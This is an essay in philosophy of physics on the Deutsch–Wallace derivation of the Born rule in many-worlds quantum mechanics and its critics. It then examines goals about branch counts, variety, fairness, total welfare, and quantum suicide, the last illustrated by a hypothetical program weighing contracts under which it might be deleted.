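Dawid and Thébault (2014), in *Against the empirical viability of the Deutsch–Wallace–Everett approach to quantum mechanics*, give a different argument against the connection between the theorem and evidence. March, in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, reconstructs it as a dilemma in which the theorem either conflicts with the evidence or is redundant. In a deviant branch, where only a third of the electrons have come out up, the theorem apparently requires an agent to keep betting as though up had a weight of 2/3, while ordinary statistical reasoning requires the agent to learn from the results and bet at about 1/3. In a normal branch, the statistics alone already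 support betting at 2/3, so the theorem seems redundant.

James Read had replied that an agent in a deviant branch would stop believing in many worlds, so the theorem would no longer apply to it. March thinks this is nearly right but treats belief as all-or-nothing. In March's version, the theorem restricts how confident an agent should be of "up" *on the supposition* that the many-worlds model is true and the electron is in a given state. That confidence is always 2/3, and it never conflicts with the data, because the data affect how much the agent believes the supposition.

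Suppose an agent thinks the many-worlds model is 99 times as likely as a rival theory on which up has a chance of 1/3. It then sees 6 ups in 20 measurements. This result is 256 times as probable under the rival theory, so the odds drop from 99 to 1 in favor of many worlds to about 5 to 2 against. The agent began by betting on up as though its probability were 0.66, and now bets as though it were 0.43. It has followed the theorem throughout. Only an agent that was certain of many worlds from the start would never learn from such results, and certainty about any other theory would have the same effect.

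March replies to the charge of redundancy that the calculation just given used the theorem. The calculation needed a figure for how strongly the many-worlds model leads one to expect 6 ups in 20, and there is no such figure without the Born rule. Without the rule, the model predicts only that every number of ups will occur somewhere. An agent in a normal branch might well notice that frequencies match weights and bet accordingly, but it couldn't count the match as evidence for the model. It would also have learned of the match only for the kinds of experiment that somebody has performed, while the Born rule covers all kinds. March adds that the difference matters in practice, because physicists who thought their data supported only the pilot-wave theory, which includes hidden particle positions, would spend their time and money on extending that theory.

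In *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, Brown and Ben Porath take the charge of redundancy more seriously. They also reject Wallace and Saunders's claim that the theorem justifies the Principal Principle, the rule that one's confidence in an event should equal its known chance. Deutsch has never wanted objective chances, so he and Wallace disagree about what their theorem proves.

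I think March wins the narrower argument. Statistics can't replace the theorem, but this shows only that Everettians need the theorem or some substitute, not that its axioms are acceptable. March allows that someone could add the Born rule to the model as a postulate, much as Greaves's fallback does. Such a theory would be coherent and would not need the theorem, but it would lose one of the attractions of Everett's account, which is that it adds nothing to quantum mechanics.

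### Agents who succeed by breaking the rules

Adlam and Barandes hold that no substitute is available either. They ask why anyone should be rational in Wallace's sense. The usual answer is that rational people are more likely to get what they want, but an Everettian can't say this, because "more likely" has no meaning until the proof is complete. In a universe where nearly everything happens somewhere, some agents break every rule of good sense and prosper all their lives. Adlam and Barandes call them "Costanza agents", after the character in the television comedy *Seinfeld* who succeeds by doing the opposite of what his instincts tell him. Alice might have such successors, and she can't dismiss them as improbable without assuming what the proof was meant to establish.

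Adlam and Barandes argue that bookmaker arguments like the one Greaves uses don't help either, because no loss is certain in a branching universe. In some branches the bookmaker fails to go through with the scheme for no reason. Wallace has suggested that branches of extremely small amplitude are not robust enough to count as real structures, which would remove these cases, but this requires a threshold for how small is too small and a justification for it.

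Physicists often neglect tiny quantities, such as the slight flattening of a planet they treat as a perfect sphere. In that case, they can use Newton's theory to calculate how much the flattening would change their observations. Adlam and Barandes argue that Everettians can't use the many-worlds model to justify neglecting a small branch in the same way, because what an observer should expect to see is the very thing in dispute. Mandolesi's sequel raises a related worry that decoherence, which Wallace uses to define the branches, may already rely on the Born rule.

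They also object to deriving probabilities from symmetry. A dartboard looks the same after a quarter turn, but we can use this to predict where a dart will land only if we know something about how people throw. The many-worlds model has the symmetry of the board but nothing that corresponds to the throw. This is a good argument against using symmetry to predict which branch will be mine. It has less force against the equal-weights step on the caring reading, where Alice is dividing her concern between two successors rather than predicting anything. If swapping their payoffs makes no physical difference once the records are gone, that is a reason to treat them alike.

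Wallace's own defence of his axioms also differs from the one that Adlam and Barandes attack, which is that obeying them makes an agent better off. He argues that an agent who widely ignores them can't make plans, because choosing and acting take time, and the agent splits repeatedly during that time. If its successors' aims had nothing to do with its own, nobody would carry out its decisions. On this view, a Costanza agent who prospers is lucky, as is someone in a single-outcome world who spends the rent on lottery tickets and wins.

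That comparison helps Wallace less than he needs. In a single-outcome world, we can call the lottery winner's plan bad because it would probably have failed, but Adlam and Barandes will ask what "bad" means for the Costanza agent, whose success was certain to occur somewhere. Papineau would answer that the single-outcome judgment has no deeper justification either. I think the critics are right that Wallace cannot argue an agent with no prior commitments into his axioms. But Alice already makes plans that take time and doesn't care about the spin of an electron for its own sake. If she also accepts that a split which changes nobody's payoff is neither good nor bad, she has most of what the proof needs, and the weights of 2/3 and 1/3 follow. Persuading an agent that objects to splitting itself would take a separate argument.

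These critics also reject Greaves's fallback. They find it odd that a basic principle of reason would refer to squared amplitudes, which most conceivable worlds don't contain. And if one may simply stipulate what people should believe or prefer given a theory, two scientists could stipulate opposite rules, and no experiment could decide between them.

### If the critics are right

If the theorem fails and the fallback is also illegitimate, Alice has no way to weigh one successor's gain against another's loss, and she can't compare Bet with Safe. Since almost any real decision helps some successors and leaves others worse off, her translated goal would hardly ever determine what she should do.

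She would also lose her evidence for the Everettian model, because without the Born rule it predicts only that all results will occur. Adlam and Barandes add that past results would be no guide to future ones, since every possible past is followed by every possible future. Other laboratories' records wouldn't help, because she couldn't use them to work out where in the branching structure she will be. Greaves hopes that caring about successors in proportion to their weight can both guide action and let results count as evidence, but admits that if it can't do the latter, Everettians have no good reason to believe their theory.

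The two losses partly cancel. An agent without evidence for the many-worlds model should again put most of its confidence in single-outcome models, where the goal "that I am rich" keeps its original meaning. It may keep some confidence in many worlds, perhaps because the theory is elegant or because its rivals cope badly with quantum field theory. If the many-worlds model can't rank Bet against Safe, it gives the agent no reason to depart from the ranking given by the models that can. So an agent persuaded by Adlam and Barandes would probably still sign Bet, which its old goal and old world model value at 4, against 3.8 for Safe.

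## Goals about how many branches there are or how they compare

So far Alice has had goals for each of her successors, and the difficulty has been how to combine them. Once she believes the many-worlds model, she can also have goals about the whole set of branches. She might want many successors, or successors who lead different lives. She might want no successor to do much worse than the others, or care only that at least one succeeds. An agent with a single-outcome model can't have these goals for its actual future, which contains one successor and one result. Deutsch and Wallace have to show that it would be irrational for Alice to have these new goals.

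Goals about how many branches there are or how they compare make sense only on the caring reading. If Alice has one future and is just unsure which, she is certain to get the same reward with or without a split that leaves every payoff unchanged. Wallace points out that she must then be indifferent to the split.

### Wanting more successors

Suppose Alice adds up the payoffs of all her successors without weighting them. She has signed Safe, which will leave two successors with 3.8 each. For a fee of 0.1, each can then measure another electron, though nothing depends on the result.

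| Plan | Successors | Payoff of each | Average by weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Safe, then an idle measurement | 4 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 14.8 |

Alice wants her successors to pay the fee, while an agent who averages by weight wants its successors to keep the money. Alice's goal violates branching indifference, but it is compatible with diachronic consistency because successors who share the goal will also want to split.

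A branch counter, who takes the unweighted average instead of the total, would pay for some splits too. Bet is worth 3 to this agent with one winner and 4 with two, so the agent would pay in advance for the winner to make an idle measurement, although the winner gains nothing from it. *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* uses a similar case to show that branch counting can't satisfy both branching indifference and diachronic consistency.

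Wallace allows that wanting more successors may seem quite reasonable, and Parfit compared division to a drug that doubles one's years of life. Someone might object that we have no duty to create extra people, however happy they would be. Person-affecting views in population ethics typically imply this. On these views, how much a person's welfare matters depends on things such as whether that person will exist anyway. But Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, uses cases like Parfit's divided man to argue that these views either face versions of their rivals' problems or are not very person-affecting after all.

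Wallace defends branching indifference with two practical objections to caring about the number of branches. The epistemic objection is that an agent who cared about it would have to keep track of every microscopic event that causes a split, such as a radioactive decay, even though none of these events has an effect the agent can detect. The small-world objection builds on Savage's point that people can make decisions only if they can pick a time when the consequences have settled and judge the results then. Branching never stops, so an agent who cared about the number of branches could not pick such a time and would have to work out how much branching each option leads to over the whole life of the universe.

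Both objections assume that a goal is rational only if an idealised agent could pursue it. Wallace supports this with the example of wanting to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. Nobody can take any step towards this goal, so anyone who professed it would choose partners on other grounds. Wallace suggests that those grounds are the person's real desires.

These arguments establish less than Wallace needs. *One world versus many* points out that people have aims they can't calculate how to achieve, such as the survival of humanity for the next billion years, and do their best anyway. The person who wants a prime number of atoms can't even do that. Alice seems better placed, because if branches can be counted at all, an extra two-way split doubles their number. Wallace replied in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum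 mechanics and its implications*, that random events all over the universe cause so much branching that it is hard to see how one could influence it. But the numbers multiply, so the extra split doubles the total however much branching there is elsewhere. A stronger version of the epistemic objection is that Alice's measurement also disturbs the air in the room, which changes all later branching by factors that she can't estimate and that may be far larger than two.

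*One world versus many* also describes a multiverse in which a practical argument of this kind leads to the wrong conclusion. Its inhabitants know that they live in a simulation. After each press of the red button, the simulators create copies of each result and write in each copy a number that follows the same rules as a weight. The inhabitants would like to value every copy equally but don't know how many there are. The only consistent rule they can follow is to treat the written numbers as measures of importance, even though the numbers mean nothing. The paper concludes that an agent may be unable to follow the best strategy, and that a strategy isn't right just because an agent can follow it. In *A formal proof*, Wallace compares an impossible strategy to advising a trader to buy only shares that will go up. The advice is useless, but it correctly describes what the trader wants.

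Branching indifference therefore depends on Wallace's other argument, that quantum mechanics doesn't define a number of branches. The simulated inhabitants are ignorant of a number that exists, whereas Alice's wish for more branches is about a feature of one approximate description of the world that an equally good description lacks. *One world versus many* objects that weights are slightly indefinite too, so no agent could rank every pair of acts as Wallace's ordering axiom requires. This is true, but weights are far less indefinite than the number of branches. Bet is worth more than Safe as long as the up branches have a total weight above about 0.633, and no reasonable way of drawing the boundaries would lower that weight from 2/3 to 0.633.

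*One world versus many* suggests a way for Alice to avoid the problem, which is to count successors by what they remember. After the spin measurement she would have two, one who remembers "up" and one who remembers "down", however finely a physicist divides the branches. If each of them read six random digits from a quantum device, there would be two million. It remains vague how different two memories must be to count separately, but many ordinary goals are vague too. This version of the goal refers to something, and Alice can act on it, though it still breaks branching indifference, since the digits affect nobody's payoff. But it is hard to see why she would want two million people who differ only in which digits they have read. If she wants many successors because they could do many different things, her goal is variety.

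### Wanting different lives

In a 2004 seminar, the philosopher Adam Elga described someone who could have a successful career in either physics or music. This person slightly prefers physics, but would like best of all to have both careers, each in some of the branches. Suppose that a spin measurement with equal weights can decide. Let physics be worth 10 and music 9, and let Alice add a bonus for variety. The bonus is 4D, where D is the combined weight of pairs of branches with different careers:

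D = Σ wᵢwⱼ, summed over all i and j whose careers differ

For an even split, D is 1/2 × 1/2 counted in both orders, or 1/2, and the bonus is 2.

| Plan | Up | Down | Average by weight | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Music | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Let the spin decide | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 11.5 |

Alice violates a principle called dominance by letting the spin decide. Dominance requires her to prefer one plan to another if it leaves every successor at least as well off and some better off. Becoming a physicist in both branches meets that condition when compared with letting the spin decide. Among Wallace's axioms, diachronic consistency rules out her choice, because the musician would rather have been a physicist.

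The argument that there is no number of branches does not apply here, because D depends only on the total weight of each career and so stays the same when the physics branches are divided more finely. *One world versus many* gives the general form of such rules, a weighted average plus further terms for pairs of branches, and calls the people who follow them "distribution engineers".

Wallace replies that Elga's options are underdescribed. Suppose you have one square of chocolate and two friends. If you had to choose, you would give it to the first friend, but you would much rather toss a coin. This preference doesn't violate dominance, even though the coin may give the chocolate to the friend you favour less, because "a friend gets it through a fair toss" is a different and better outcome than "a friend gets it because I favoured her". Likewise, Alice may value being a musician as a result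 of the spin more highly than being one by choice.

This explains some people's preference, but not Elga's. If Alice likes not having to make the decision herself, the spin's role in determining her career is a fact about each successor's own past. If she wants variety, she values the musician's life more because somebody in another branch is a physicist. The description of the musician's reward must then include the other branch, as in "musician, while another successor is a physicist". Alice can't give this reward to all her successors, because then none of them would be a physicist. The new description therefore preserves dominance but violates the proof's axiom of reward availability, which requires that every reward can go to all of them.

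Ordinary decision theory has the same trouble with the chocolate, since nobody can guarantee that a particular friend wins a fair toss. In *A formal proof*, Wallace acknowledges that the theory couldn't be applied if the value of every outcome depended on how it came about. It works because most goals don't depend on that. He similarly treats variety as a local exception that doesn't affect how people should bet on the experiments that test quantum mechanics. At one Oxford discussion, somebody proposed an agent who must choose which of two civilisations to start on a newly habitable planet, and Wallace found such cases contrived. *One world versus many* suggests a less exotic case, in which a divided society could develop differently in different branches as a political compromise. That society would be making ordinary policy decisions by a rule that breaks the axioms.

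### Wanting fairness, or at least one success

Price compares Alice's position to that of somebody dividing goods among a group. Adding up benefits always allows a large loss to one person if the gains to others are big enough, and many people think that wrong. A fair-minded Alice could take the weighted average and subtract a penalty for the gaps between successors:

V = Σ wᵢuᵢ − 2 Σ wᵢwⱼ|uᵢ − uⱼ|

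The second sum runs over all pairs in both orders. If Alice wants at least one great success, she could instead look only at the best branch. We can compare these goals by adding a third contract, Raise, which pays more than Safe in both branches.

| Contract | Up (weight 2/3) | Down (weight 1/3) | Average by weight | Fairness | Best branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
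| Raise | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.77 | 4.5 |
| Bet | 6 | 0 | 4 | −1.33 | 6 |

Each rule picks a different contract. The fair-minded Alice chooses Safe over Raise even though this leaves both successors worse off, so she violates dominance and, with it, diachronic consistency. Price defends this kind of choice with the example of a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. No child does worse under the second will, but Price expects many of us to reject it as unjust.

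Wallace replies in *A formal proof* that Alice can get most of what Price wants by changing her utilities. If she lowers the value of receiving 0 to −3, Bet is worth only 3 and she signs Safe, without breaking any axiom. He says he isn't inclined to make such a change himself: "Call me callous." If Price means that no benefit can justify a terrible result for anyone, however small that person's weight, the rule breaks continuity, because it allows a terrible result with zero weight but forbids one with any positive weight. The rule would also forbid nearly everything, since almost every act has terrible results in some branch.

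The first reply accounts for concern about people who are badly off, but not about gaps between them. An agent with Wallace's revised utilities still chooses Raise over Safe, because the value of a payoff to one successor doesn't depend on what the others receive. Alice's old utilities already allowed for her dislike of risk. If she lowers the value she gives a payoff of 0 only after learning that someone will certainly receive it, the new model has changed what she wants.

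Price doesn't think such a change is irrational, because he holds that rationality doesn't determine what people want. He argues that the Deutsch–Wallace rule itself ranks whole sets of branches, so someone who ranks them differently just has a different preference about the same real things. The axioms can't settle the matter, because they assume that all value lies inside single branches. In a single-outcome model, this assumption excludes very little, since the other possibilities aren't real and there is no inequality between actual people in different outcomes.

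In a 2007 panel discussion, Greaves answered that dividing goods among successors differs from dividing them among other people because all the successors are Alice. People trade off benefits within their own lives, and nobody thinks it unfair to spend Sunday studying for an exam on Monday. Price replies that it makes no difference in decision theory whether the beneficiaries are oneself. The comparison with studying is also imperfect, because the person who studies on Sunday is there to enjoy the result on Monday, while the successor who gets 0 never receives any of the other's 6.

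Price seems right that Alice can care about how her successors compare without reasoning badly. But his example gives her less reason to turn down Raise than it first appears. The seventh child will grow up with six richer siblings and may conclude that their parent loved the others more, whereas Alice's successors will never meet and she has no favourite among them. A fair-minded person might therefore refuse Bet, to spare the successor who would get 0, and still accept Raise, as the revised utilities allow.

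Price gives a milder version of the rule of looking only at the best branch. He suggests that unequal good luck is less objectionable than unequal bad luck, so an Everettian might like lotteries in which nearly all successors make a trivial sacrifice and one is certain to win the jackpot. Suppose that a ticket pays 6 with a weight of 1/1,000 and otherwise leaves 3.7. Its weighted average is about 3.70, less than Safe, but an agent who wants at least one big success would buy it, even if the weight of winning were one in a billion, and would refuse only if that weight were exactly zero. This violates solution continuity, which Wallace defends by arguing that no physical agent can make infinitely fine distinctions between acts.

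Alice could require the success to have a noticeable weight. *One world versus many* describes agents who care only about the successor at a chosen percentile. Suppose Alice chooses the one who does better than 99 per cent of the others by weight. She then violates diachronic consistency. Suppose a measurement has an outcome of weight 1/5 in which her successor gets a voucher. The holder can cash it for 1, or enter a draw that pays 6 with weight 1/25 and otherwise nothing. Before the measurement, Alice wants the holder to cash it, because the draw would yield 6 with a total weight of only 0.8 per cent, which is below her 1 per cent threshold. After the measurement, the holder gives the prize a weight of 4 per cent, which is above the threshold, and enters the draw. *One world versus many* accepts that percentile rules have this fault, and takes it as a reason to doubt that diachronic consistency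 is compulsory.

One agent in the paper wants its best-off successor to win by as wide a margin as possible. It would choose payoffs of 6 and 0 over payoffs of 6 and 3, which violates dominance because it harms one successor without helping the other. The paper describes this outlook as "coherent, if ungenerous", which seems fair. An agent can be consistent and still be spiteful towards its own successors, just as it can be towards its neighbours.

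### Total welfare when worlds multiply

An agent may also care about everyone's welfare, regardless of who they are. The online essay *Ethics in Many Worlds* argues that branching would then make later events vastly more important than earlier ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that every world splits into two each day, so that after ten days there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, worlds for each one today. You can give a friend a five-hour spa visit today or a two-hour visit in ten days. Today's visit gives one person five hours of pleasure, while the later one gives 1,024 people two hours each, or 2,048 hours in all. For unpleasant things, sooner is better, so an hour at the dentist today is preferable to half an hour in ten days, which would add up to 512 hours.

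The agent needn't be confident in the model for this to matter. If it gives the doubling model a probability of 1 per cent, and otherwise expects a single world, the later visit has an expected total of about 22 hours, against five for the visit today. Real branching happens far more often than once a day, so almost any confidence in such a model would make the far future dominate every decision. An agent that cared about average welfare instead of the total would avoid this problem, but the essay notes that average views also have strange implications.

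The essay acknowledges that a philosopher of physics thought its argument probably depends on counting branches. It replies that people, like branches, are imprecise patterns, and that the argument requires only that there be more people, not an exact number of them. But the number of branches is too indefinite even to say whether there are more.

Wallace gave Wiblin and Harris two further answers. The first was that increasing all utilities as the universe grows only changes the units. This is correct if the same factor applies to every option, but here the later visit is multiplied by 1,024 and today's by one. The second was that the order of the act and the branching doesn't matter. Whether someone kicks a kitten now or waits until there are a million branches, the result is a million branches with a kicked kitten in their history. A reader of the essay made a similar point about pleasant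 memories. But if pain matters when somebody feels it, this answer isn't enough, because on the branching picture one kitten feels the early kick and a million feel the late one.

Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, replies that the worlds don't increase in number at all. Following the cosmologist Max Tegmark, he suggests that they were always there and merely become different from one another. This is the diverging picture that Wilson and Saunders prefer, and on it the million kittens exist before the early kick too. It also changes the totals for the spa:

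| Method of adding up | 5 hours today | 2 hours on day 10 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count worlds that split | 5 | 2,048 | Day 10 |
| Count worlds that were always separate | 5,120 | 2,048 | Today |
| Weight the worlds | 5 | 2 | Today |

Wallace thinks the splitting and diverging pictures may be two descriptions of the same reality. If they are, an agent that counts worlds will choose differently depending on which description it uses. An agent that uses weights instead will make the same choice under both. Each split divides a branch's weight among the new branches, so the total stays at one and the later visit gains no weight from the splitting.

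### Should a person's worth shrink with weight?

Weighting restores the familiar ranking, but it seems to conflict with the reason for impartial concern. Distance in space doesn't make suffering less bad, because the person suffers just as much. By the same reasoning, a branch's low weight shouldn't make suffering in it less bad. As Vaidman observed, nobody can feel the weight of their branch. *Ethics in Many Worlds* therefore calls it strange that two experiences that feel exactly alike could differ enormously in moral importance.

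*One world versus many* gives an example of what could explain why some branches matter more than others. In one of its imaginary multiverses, the simulators create one universe for each result but make all feelings three times as intense in the universe where the result is 0. The inhabitants would have good reason to give that universe three times the importance, as if there were three copies of it. But quantum mechanics doesn't make experiences more intense in branches with more weight, and it doesn't provide a definite number of copies.

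One reply is that weight is a more general way of counting. A utilitarian multiplies the value of an experience by the number of people who have it, without supposing that each person feels it more. Weight would serve as the multiplier where there are no separate people to count. Greaves similarly writes that successors with low weight aren't less real, but that "there is less of them". Price can't see why this should affect our concern for someone who is fully real. His objection is reasonable if "less of them" is supposed to explain why weight matters, because the phrase mostly restates the claim that it does.

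Another reader of the essay gave a better reason, that it would be odd to weigh other people's experiences differently from our own. Suppose a patient accepts the Deutsch–Wallace argument and must choose between two treatments. One cures her in branches with a total weight of 0.9, and the other in branches with a total of 0.3. She wants the first. A doctor who thought that weight had no moral importance would see some cured and some uncured successors either way, and might choose the second because it was cheaper. He would be overruling the only person affected. If she may use weights for herself, impartial concern for her gives the doctor a reason to use them too, although this argument doesn't show that she is right to use them.

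The essay's discussion also raises the worry that the present must matter far less than yesterday did, since our branch now has only a tiny part of yesterday's weight. This worry comes from comparing one of today's branches with the whole of yesterday's branch, whose weight is now divided among its many successors. An agent deciding what to do can divide every weight by that of its present branch, so its whole future again has a weight of one.

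It is also hard to do without branch weights. The writer David Pearce, whom Vinding quotes, argues that believers in many worlds should drive with extreme caution, to minimise the number of branches in which they injure someone. But he accepts that no driver can avoid injuring people in some branches. Careful driving reduces the weight of those branches, and without weights it is unclear what the caution achieves. Vinding answers that extreme caution can also cause harm, by making people less effective at preventing suffering, and that we should already have been minimising expected harm. Wallace told Wiblin and Harris that someone who drove home drunk without an accident might now think worse of it, knowing that a victim died in another branch, though he thought a clear view of small risks should have been worrying enough before.

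Pruss (2021) argues that if quantum mechanics describes a multiverse, total reality is the same whatever we do. He concludes that nobody can relieve any suffering or add any joy, and that the part of ethics concerned with consequences has no purpose. In *Every History*, Knutzen raises a parallel problem for an infinite universe in which every history allowed by the laws of nature is actual, and concludes that principles of promoting value must have a restricted scope.

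In the case of branches, an agent can answer Pruss without restricting its concern. The doctor's choice may barely change which outcomes occur somewhere, but it does change their weights. If she gives the better treatment, the patient recovers in 90 per cent of the future by weight instead of 30 per cent. Nor does another version of the doctor automatically make the opposite choice and cancel the benefit. Wallace argues in the interview that considered decisions aren't random events in the brain, and he doubts that there is any branch in which he decided to shoot someone that morning. An impartial agent can therefore still do good if it weights branches. Without weights it has no answer to Pruss, because the patient recovers in some branches and dies in others whichever treatment the doctor gives.

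## Goals about survival when some branches contain no successor

The contracts so far have left Alice a successor in every branch. If some branches contain none, a goal such as "that my future experience is good" becomes ambiguous, because a branch without a successor could count as a bad future for the agent or as no part of its future at all. The quantum suicide argument relies on the second reading. Its conclusion is that believers in many worlds who care only about their own experience lose nothing by taking a deadly gamble, since they will survive it in some branch. This conclusion doesn't follow from the physics, and prominent defenders of many worlds reject it. In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien (2025) counts Sean Carroll, Papineau and Wallace among those who reject it, and Max Tegmark among those who think one should expect to survive.

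### Two formulas for one goal

Suppose the agent is a computer program that has no backup and cares only about its own experience. The usual electron measurement produces an up branch with weight 2/3 and a down branch with weight 1/3. Under a contract called Wager, the program receives 6 in the down branch, but in the up branch its operators delete it before it can register the result. The Safe contract still pays 3.8 in both branches.

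The program can average over the successors it will have, or it can sum over all the weight and enter 0 where it has no successor:

Average over survivors = (Σ wᵢuᵢ)/W

Sum over all weight = Σ wᵢuᵢ

Both sums run over the branches with a successor, and W is the total weight of those branches.

| Contract | Up (weight 2/3) | Down (weight 1/3) | W | Average over survivors | Sum over all weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
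| Wager | no successor | 6 | 1/3 | 6 | 2 |
| Safe | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Bet | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A program signs Wager if it averages and Safe if it sums. The sum is W times the average, so the two formulas agree whenever every branch has a successor. Choices between contracts like Bet and Safe therefore can't show which formula an agent follows.

Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, traces the whole dispute to the habit of treating two quantities as interchangeable. The first is a result's measure, the amount of consciousness that sees it, which he assumes is proportional to branch weight. The second is the result's effective probability, which is its share of the total measure. The habit comes from ordinary life, where the total stays constant. When some branches lose their observer, the total falls, so each surviving branch has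 a larger share of it, but the amount of consciousness in that branch stays the same.

The program's choice doesn't depend very much on the value of 0 for deletion, which may look arbitrary because the zero point of a utility scale usually is. If deletion is worth d, Wager is worth 2 + (2/3)d, which exceeds 3.8 only if d is above 2.7, so deletion would have to be a good deal better than carrying on with a payoff of 0.

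How the program treated risks of deletion when it still believed in a single outcome doesn't settle the matter. Suppose it always refused contracts like Wager. A program that sums would do this, but so would one whose goal was to have a future and for that future to go well on average. In the old model, Wager gave the second program a 2/3 chance of no future at all, so it also valued Wager at 2. Being deleted in this outcome and being deleted everywhere were the same event. They are different events in the many-worlds model, because after Wager the program has no successor in branches carrying most of the weight but is certain to have one in the rest. Its past refusals don't show which of the two it was trying to avoid.

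### The argument for expecting to survive

Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, gave the argument its best-known form, although he was interested in testing the many-worlds account rather than in advising anyone. Peter Lewis later extended it to choices, as a criticism of a closely related theory. Applied to the program, the full argument has four steps:

1. After the measurement, the program is still running in some branch.
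2. Nobody experiences being deleted, so the program should be certain that it will find itself running.
3. A goal about one's own future experience depends only on what one should expect to experience.
4. The program should therefore value Wager by its surviving successors alone, at 6.

Anyone who accepts the model must accept that the program survives somewhere. But Tegmark's version also assumes that "exactly one observer" has perceptions both before and after the event. Mallah objects that this way of counting implies too much. If the survivor in one branch counts as the whole original observer, then a harmless measurement, which leaves a successor in each branch, must double the observer. Measuring spins would then create people, and it would be wrong to neglect doing so.

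The blog essay *Expecting Immortality* (2007) quotes David Lewis's view that nobody should expect the experience of being dead, because "there is no such experience". The essay replies that an expectation can be negative, since someone can give part of their expectation to a branch by not expecting any further experiences there. If the successor in that branch is briefly aware before dying, the agent should anticipate that awareness and nothing after it.

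Peter Lewis proposed a calculation for the same idea, in which the agent rescales the weights of the surviving branches "until they sum to one". Papineau calls this premature. The successor who emerges from Wager can be certain of having survived, since survival is an accomplished fact in that branch. The program that signs the contract is at an earlier point, from which branches with 2/3 of the weight lead to deletion, and it has no reason to borrow its successor's certainty. O'Brien answers that Papineau assumes there are objective probabilities for the program to match. In the many-worlds model there are only weights, and how an agent should turn weights into expectations is the very point in dispute. (On the uncertainty reading with diverging worlds, the program would simply be ignorant of whether it belonged to a doomed world, and Wager would be the same gamble as before.)

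O'Brien distinguishes two questions that "What should I expect?" can mean. The first is what will happen, which the Born rule answers. The second is where the agent should expect to find itself, given that it has successors somewhere. Branches with no successor are irrelevant to the second question, so we can leave them out when answering it without altering the Born rule. He compares this to someone asking what sort of home they could provide if they had a child. Their income in the branches where they remain childless is irrelevant.

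The comparison is a good one, but it supports the other side. A person deciding *whether* to have a child can't ignore the childless branches, because the choice is between having a child and not having one. The program faces the same kind of choice when it compares Wager with Safe. Even if it is certain that any successor it has will receive 6, it still has to ask how much of its future should contain a successor. What it expects to receive if it survives doesn't determine how much it should value surviving.

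### Is deletion a loss?

The third step, which limits the goal to what the agent will experience, would make sense if only experiences had value and an empty branch were neither good nor bad. Papineau's example of a gardener who cares about a garden that nobody will see shows that people can value other things. Papineau adds that this defence fails even for an agent who values only experience. Choices depend on how outcomes compare, so if a branch with good experiences is valuable, a branch without them is worse, whatever number we assign to it. He also points out that, by the same reasoning, an agent should take deadly risks in a single-outcome world, where an outcome without experience would also be "of no consequence".

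Carroll makes a similar point in Lit Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act*, an extract from his 2019 book. In a single classical universe, most people would object to a sudden death that they never noticed. They couldn't mind it afterwards, but they mind now, while they are alive and have plans for the rest of their lives. Carroll thinks it is just as reasonable to want a long and happy life for all one's future versions. The program may be halfway through a long proof that it looks forward to finishing. Under Wager, two-thirds of its future by weight lacks the satisfaction of finishing, and the successor who completes the proof can't make up for this, since nothing passes between branches.

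O'Brien thinks these replies miss what is special about many worlds. In a single universe, death ends all of a person's experience, but in the many-worlds model some successor always carries on. If psychological continuity is what matters, as Parfit held, the program's experience never ends and merely fails to split. O'Brien also limits the claim to value that derives from personal experience, so it doesn't cover concern for the bereaved, or for a finished proof for its own sake.

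This makes the position consistent only for an agent whose goal was to have some future experience, no matter how much of the weight contains it. Mallah tests for such a goal by asking whether someone would rather relive exactly the same moments or have no further life. Someone who would choose the repetition wants more experience, even when it adds nothing new. Mallah discussed the question with defenders of the argument, and he reports that all of them turned out to want more measure and had supposed that the gamble wouldn't reduce it.

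Another of his arguments doesn't depend on what people say they want. Suppose the operators wait a few minutes after an up result before they delete the program. Two successors then exist, one safe and one doomed, and signing the contract was plainly bad for the doomed one. If the operators delete the program immediately, the survivor ends up in the same physical state as it would have with the delay, so it gains nothing. Immediate deletion therefore leaves the program no better off overall, apart from sparing the doomed successor a few minutes' fear.

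### The preference for fewer successors

Wallace observed in 2005 that the argument violates dominance. A contract that pays 6 in both branches adds a good life to Wager's up branch and takes nothing from its down branch, but an agent that averages over survivors values both contracts at 6 and is indifferent between them.

More seriously, averaging over survivors gives an agent a reason to remove any successor who does slightly worse than the rest, even one with an excellent life. Suppose a third contract pays 6 in the down branch and 5.9 in the up branch. Its average is about 5.93, so the agent prefers Wager, which deletes the successor who would have had 5.9. A defender could say that nobody in the empty branch is worse off. That defence fails if the deletion comes a few minutes after the split, because the branch then contains someone who would much rather keep the 5.9.

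Averaging over survivors also makes the value jump when the weight of the surviving branches reaches zero. If the prize branch has weight w and the agent is deleted in all the others, the average is 6 for every w above zero, however small, while the sum falls smoothly towards 0 as w does. After ten successful rounds of Wager, the surviving branches have a total weight of 1/59,049. If the prize comes at the end, an agent that averages still values the whole series at 6, while one that sums values it at about 0.0001.

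Wallace was sceptical of the argument but didn't think his programme had to refute it. He treated it as a local exception, as he did the wish for variety. In his view, the argument applies only to agents who disappear instantly when they lose and who care only about their own feelings.

### From one gamble to immortality

Quantum immortality extends the argument to every danger. Whatever the threat, the agent survives in some branch of tiny weight, so an agent that ignores branches where it has no successor should expect to live forever.

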